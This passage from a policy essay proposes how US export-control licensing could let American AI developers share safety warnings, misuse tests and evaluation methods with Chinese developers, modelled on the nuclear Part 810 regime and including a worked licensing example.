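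A company could disguise consulting work as a warning. This would be risky because Commerce would receive a copy, and the company would have little to sell if the permission covered only one fault in one system. A more serious drawback is that the government would lose its chance to object first. An intelligence agency might know of the same flaw in a Chinese model and want to keep it open for its own use. If officials let companies warn immediately, they would have to accept that some warnings will lead to such flaws being fixed.

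### A presumption of approval that means something

An AI licence could copy the 2018 nuclear policy's presumption of approval for safety technology and apply it to defined items, such as the design of a misuse test. It would also need to specify who does the technical analysis and which presumption takes precedence when two apply, neither of which the 2018 policy specifies.

BIS now rarely grants licences for companies on the Entity List. It reports granting only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its whole term. If any doubt could overturn a presumption of approval, officials would probably refuse safety requests for listed companies too. Officials who refuse a request should have to identify the harm they expect and explain why sharing a less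 detailed version of the information would not avoid it.

Lawfare has proposed a more modest first step for biology, in which the government would clarify how existing export tools can support safety testing and then make targeted changes to the rules. Clear guidance might also be enough for much ordinary exchange with China, and BIS could issue it without deciding any licence applications.

### Checking recipients

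The nuclear policy made its presumptions of approval for technology and equipment depend on an end-user check. Commerce has a similar system, built mainly for goods. Of the 1,840 checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025, 1,786 took place after shipment. An inspector can visit a factory to see whether a machine is still there, but can't find out that way who has read a test manual.

Checks made beforehand can also fail. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, sold chip-design tools to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS found that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was, and its combined penalties came to $140 million. Officials should therefore check who would attend an AI safety workshop and who else employs them, as well as the company's name. These checks should be only a second line of defence,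 since the information may spread beyond the people checked.

The ENFORCE Act, a bill in Congress, would introduce stricter checks. According to the American Action Forum, it would allow the Commerce Department to require American AI laboratories to take security precautions before working with Chinese laboratories linked to the military. Because the bill would restrict some cooperation that the law now allows freely, it could either complement a safety permission or override it.

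The bar on CGN contained no stated exception for safety. An AI rule could avoid this gap by setting different conditions for different kinds of safety help. Any company could receive a safety warning, even if it was on a restricted list. After a quick review, a listed company could also learn how its own model performed on a dangerous test. Before sharing the test's method, officials would check why the company was listed, and they would refuse if the reason was work for the armed forces.

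The number of restricted companies could also grow suddenly. Commerce's "Affiliates Rule" would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Commerce suspended the rule during trade negotiations, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, a Chinese developer could lose access to safety help solely because of who owns it.

### Promises from Beijing

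Waiting for Beijing's letters of assurance caused some of the longest delays in nuclear licensing. Washington and Beijing could use the AI dialogue to agree a standard text, as the United Arab Emirates did for nuclear transfers, and then rely on one exchange of notes for every later request.

An AI licence would also need different terms on whether the recipient can share the information further. The nuclear terms were meant to stop reactor designs from spreading. But if the United States warns a recipient about a fault in a model, it should want the recipient to tell every other developer whose model has the same fault. Limits on further sharing make sense only for dangerous material, such as the exact questions that make a model explain how to grow a virus. Beijing has its own reasons to keep those questions from terrorists, so its promise to do so would be fairly credible. A promise to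 keep ordinary test methods from its own army would be much less credible, and no approval should depend on it.

The recipient should get warnings, and results for its own model, without having to promise anything first. Delay would leave the fault unfixed, and the American public may be exposed to it too.

### Deadlines

Commerce regulations already set deadlines for licence applications. BIS has nine days for an initial review, other agencies then have 30 days to give their views, and the whole process is supposed to end or go to the president within 90 days. Only 22 percent of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits within the legal limit. The Energy Department usually missed its internal targets. Deadlines therefore seem to need a consequence for agencies that miss them.

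For items on the approved list, the rule could copy the 45-day period of the nuclear fast track, but let an AI company proceed if officials haven't answered by then, whereas a nuclear company must keep waiting. This risks letting something harmful through because an overworked official never reviewed the request, and it might encourage officials to refuse everything on day 44. The short list limits the first risk, and requiring written reasons would make blanket refusals more embarrassing.

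If Congress finds automatic approval too dangerous for China, a request still unanswered on day 45 could instead go to one named official, who must decide within a week. CSIS suggests that an oversight body could use a live dashboard or a quarterly report to monitor whether BIS meets each time limit. This would put some pressure on BIS without revealing the sensitive contents of applications.

### Reports and penalties

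Section 3136 required the Energy Department to tell Congress about authorizations for China, in some cases beforehand. The Commerce Department has had a similar duty since 2025. Each year it must report on its end-use checks and on export licence applications involving companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military users (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that those applications would likely take longer to process, because officials would look harder at anything Congress might question.

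An AI safety licence should keep the yearly report and drop any advance notice. The report's public part should give the number of safety requests, approvals and refusals, and how long each type took. Outsiders could then judge whether the scheme worked, which they still cannot do for the 2018 nuclear safety exception. Details of faults and recipients could go to the committees in confidence.

The Commerce Department's penalties suit sales better than advice. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid about $252 million in 2026, the legal maximum of twice the value of the exports involved. If a company gives away a safety method, there is no sale value on which to base the penalty, so the maximum is a fixed amount per violation, which Congress set at $300,000 in 2018 and which rises with inflation. A leading AI company would hardly notice a fine of that size. Losing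 the right to use the standing permissions might worry it more, and wilful violations already carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

Honest mistakes need different treatment from deliberate violations. An engineer who reveals too much at a workshop should have a reason to tell the company, and the company should have a reason to tell the Commerce Department. When the German firm Bosch reported its own violations, the Justice Department declined to prosecute it, though the company still paid a civil penalty of about $36 million. An AI rule could promise lighter treatment to anyone who reports an accidental disclosure within ten days, so that officials would at least know what had been revealed.

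### Revocation

The grounds for revoking a nuclear authorization, such as a false statement or a failure to report, would also suit an AI licence. Evidence that the recipient had used the help to attack someone or build a weapon would be an additional ground. Revocation would mainly stop later workshops and updates.

Except in urgent cases, Commerce should have to give its reasons and hear the company before ending a safety exchange. A company will not spend months preparing one if Commerce can end it by letter without giving a reason. In the Anthropic case, Tech Policy Press reported that two weeks after the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for one of the models. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that his letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

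Trade disputes are more likely than misconduct to cause trouble. Congress could guard against a repeat of the 2025 suspension of licences for nuclear plant parts by requiring that any suspension of safety help be based on a finding about the recipient or the information. Even during such a suspension, the permission to give warnings should remain in force.

### What China might not send back

American rules cover only what goes to China, and China has its own controls on what its companies send abroad. They need a licence to send dual-use items to anyone on the Commerce Ministry's export control list. In November the ministry extended its suspension of these controls for 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended by two months its suspension of measures against some American firms on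 its "unreliable entity list", which Chinese companies must otherwise apply to do business with (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). Both extensions began on 10 November, so they expire at about the same time as the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. If the trade truce fails in January, safety exchange could become harder in both directions at once.

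Chinese data law is a more lasting obstacle. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and a developer may not know whether records of dangerous conversations with its model qualify. Since 2021, China has also required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to share details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's supplier. It is unclear whether an AI model's dangerous answers count as such flaws. If they do, a Chinese laboratory could tell OpenAI about a problem in an OpenAI model but could not tell Anthropic that a Chinese model had the same problem.

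The reporting duty also means that an American warning might reach the Chinese government within two days. This is another reason to send only information that could safely spread throughout China.

Part 810 does not require the recipient to give anything in return. An AI rule could also let Americans share warnings without requiring anything back, since warnings protect Americans too. US officials could still use the dialogue to ask China to let its engineers share similar information. Without that permission, Chinese engineers might learn a lot at a joint workshop but be unable to discuss their own results.

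### One request, from application to final report

Suppose an American developer wants to help a Chinese one adopt a test for biological misuse that compares how volunteers perform with and without an AI model. Neither company is on the Entity List, and advice about choosing volunteers needs no licence. But some of the test's tasks describe work with dangerous viruses, and the Commerce Department controls the export of some of that knowledge.

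The American company already has a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled material. It has one because many leading biosecurity experts are foreigners, and Lawfare notes that sharing certain biological information with them can fall under export controls even in a San Francisco office. Just Security has published a proposal that the leading AI laboratories use such plans for their foreign staff. The company could extend its plan to cover the Chinese visitors.

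On 1 March 2027 the applicant asks BIS for a licence to send a manual and 20 sample tasks and to hold a two-day workshop. The application names the recipient, the version of the Chinese model and the people who will attend. By 10 March BIS has finished its initial review, sent the file to Defense, Energy and State, and asked CAISI for a technical opinion.

The answers arrive by 9 April. Energy's biologists object to the sample tasks because, taken together, the tasks show which steps a weapon maker would find hardest. CAISSI suggests replacing them with tasks about a harmless microbe, which would teach the same method of grading. The end-user check shows that one of the Chinese engineers also teaches at a military university. On 15 April, day 45, BIS approves the manual, the replacement tasks and the workshop, but not that engineer's attendance. Beijing's standard assurance is already on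 file, so BIS doesn't have to wait for it.

The workshop takes place on 4 and 5 May. On the second afternoon, a visitor asks how American testers get the best performance out of a model, and an American engineer describes a technique the licence does not cover. The company reports this to BIS the following week. BIS decides the technique is close to published work and issues a warning. The company also sends its first regular report by 3 June, within 30 days of starting, as Part 810 requires for nuclear work.

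Over the summer the Chinese developer writes its own tasks and runs the test. In August it tells the Americans that it has restricted some of the model's answers, but its lawyers will not let it send the detailed scores. So the American company can confirm in its final report, due on 30 September, that the developer adopted the test, but not that the model became safer. The developer publishes its weights, so CAISSI could find out by running its own test on the old and new versions.

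Without the special deadline, the decision would have come in late September if it had taken the median time in the CSIS survey for firms that export mainly to China. By then the developer might have released another model without testing it.

### Publication, official channels and an industry association

Publication needs no licence and reaches every developer at once. It is the best route for general methods and would have worked for most of the manual in the example. In October the American company Scale, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a test that helps government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Publication also has some constitutional protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but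 argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. A written safety analysis surely has a stronger claim to protection than weights do.

However, nobody can take information back once it is published. Khawam (2026) makes this point about model weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and it applies equally to a list of questions that defeats a model's safeguards.

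Governments could use a channel between them to warn each other privately about faults that developers have not yet fixed. As with the Energy Department's own projects in Beijing, no company would need a licence, and officials could weigh each message against intelligence that companies never see. But a warning would have to pass through two bureaucracies before it reached an engineer. The channel also depends on officials who know each other and have practised using it, which is why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking". It is also unclear what American officials could share. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration's unpublished framework for advanced AI may or may not prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

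An industry association would be closer to the engineers. WANO has kept American and Chinese reactor operators in contact through years of bad relations, and AI companies could use a similar body to exchange incident reports and privately press careless members to improve. The closest existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, began in 2023 with four American companies. Chinese developers would have to join it or help found another. Competitors might also withhold embarrassing information. WANO's members cooperate because they all fear an accident, but that fear may be weaker in AI, where a company may hope to gain customers from a rival's accident.

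Membership in an association would not remove the legal problem either, because confidential reports are not published and some likely members are on the Entity List. But the association could hold one licence for all its members, with one set of rules about what they may exchange and one yearly report. Commerce, whose staff is depleted, would then review those rules once instead of examining hundreds of separate requests.
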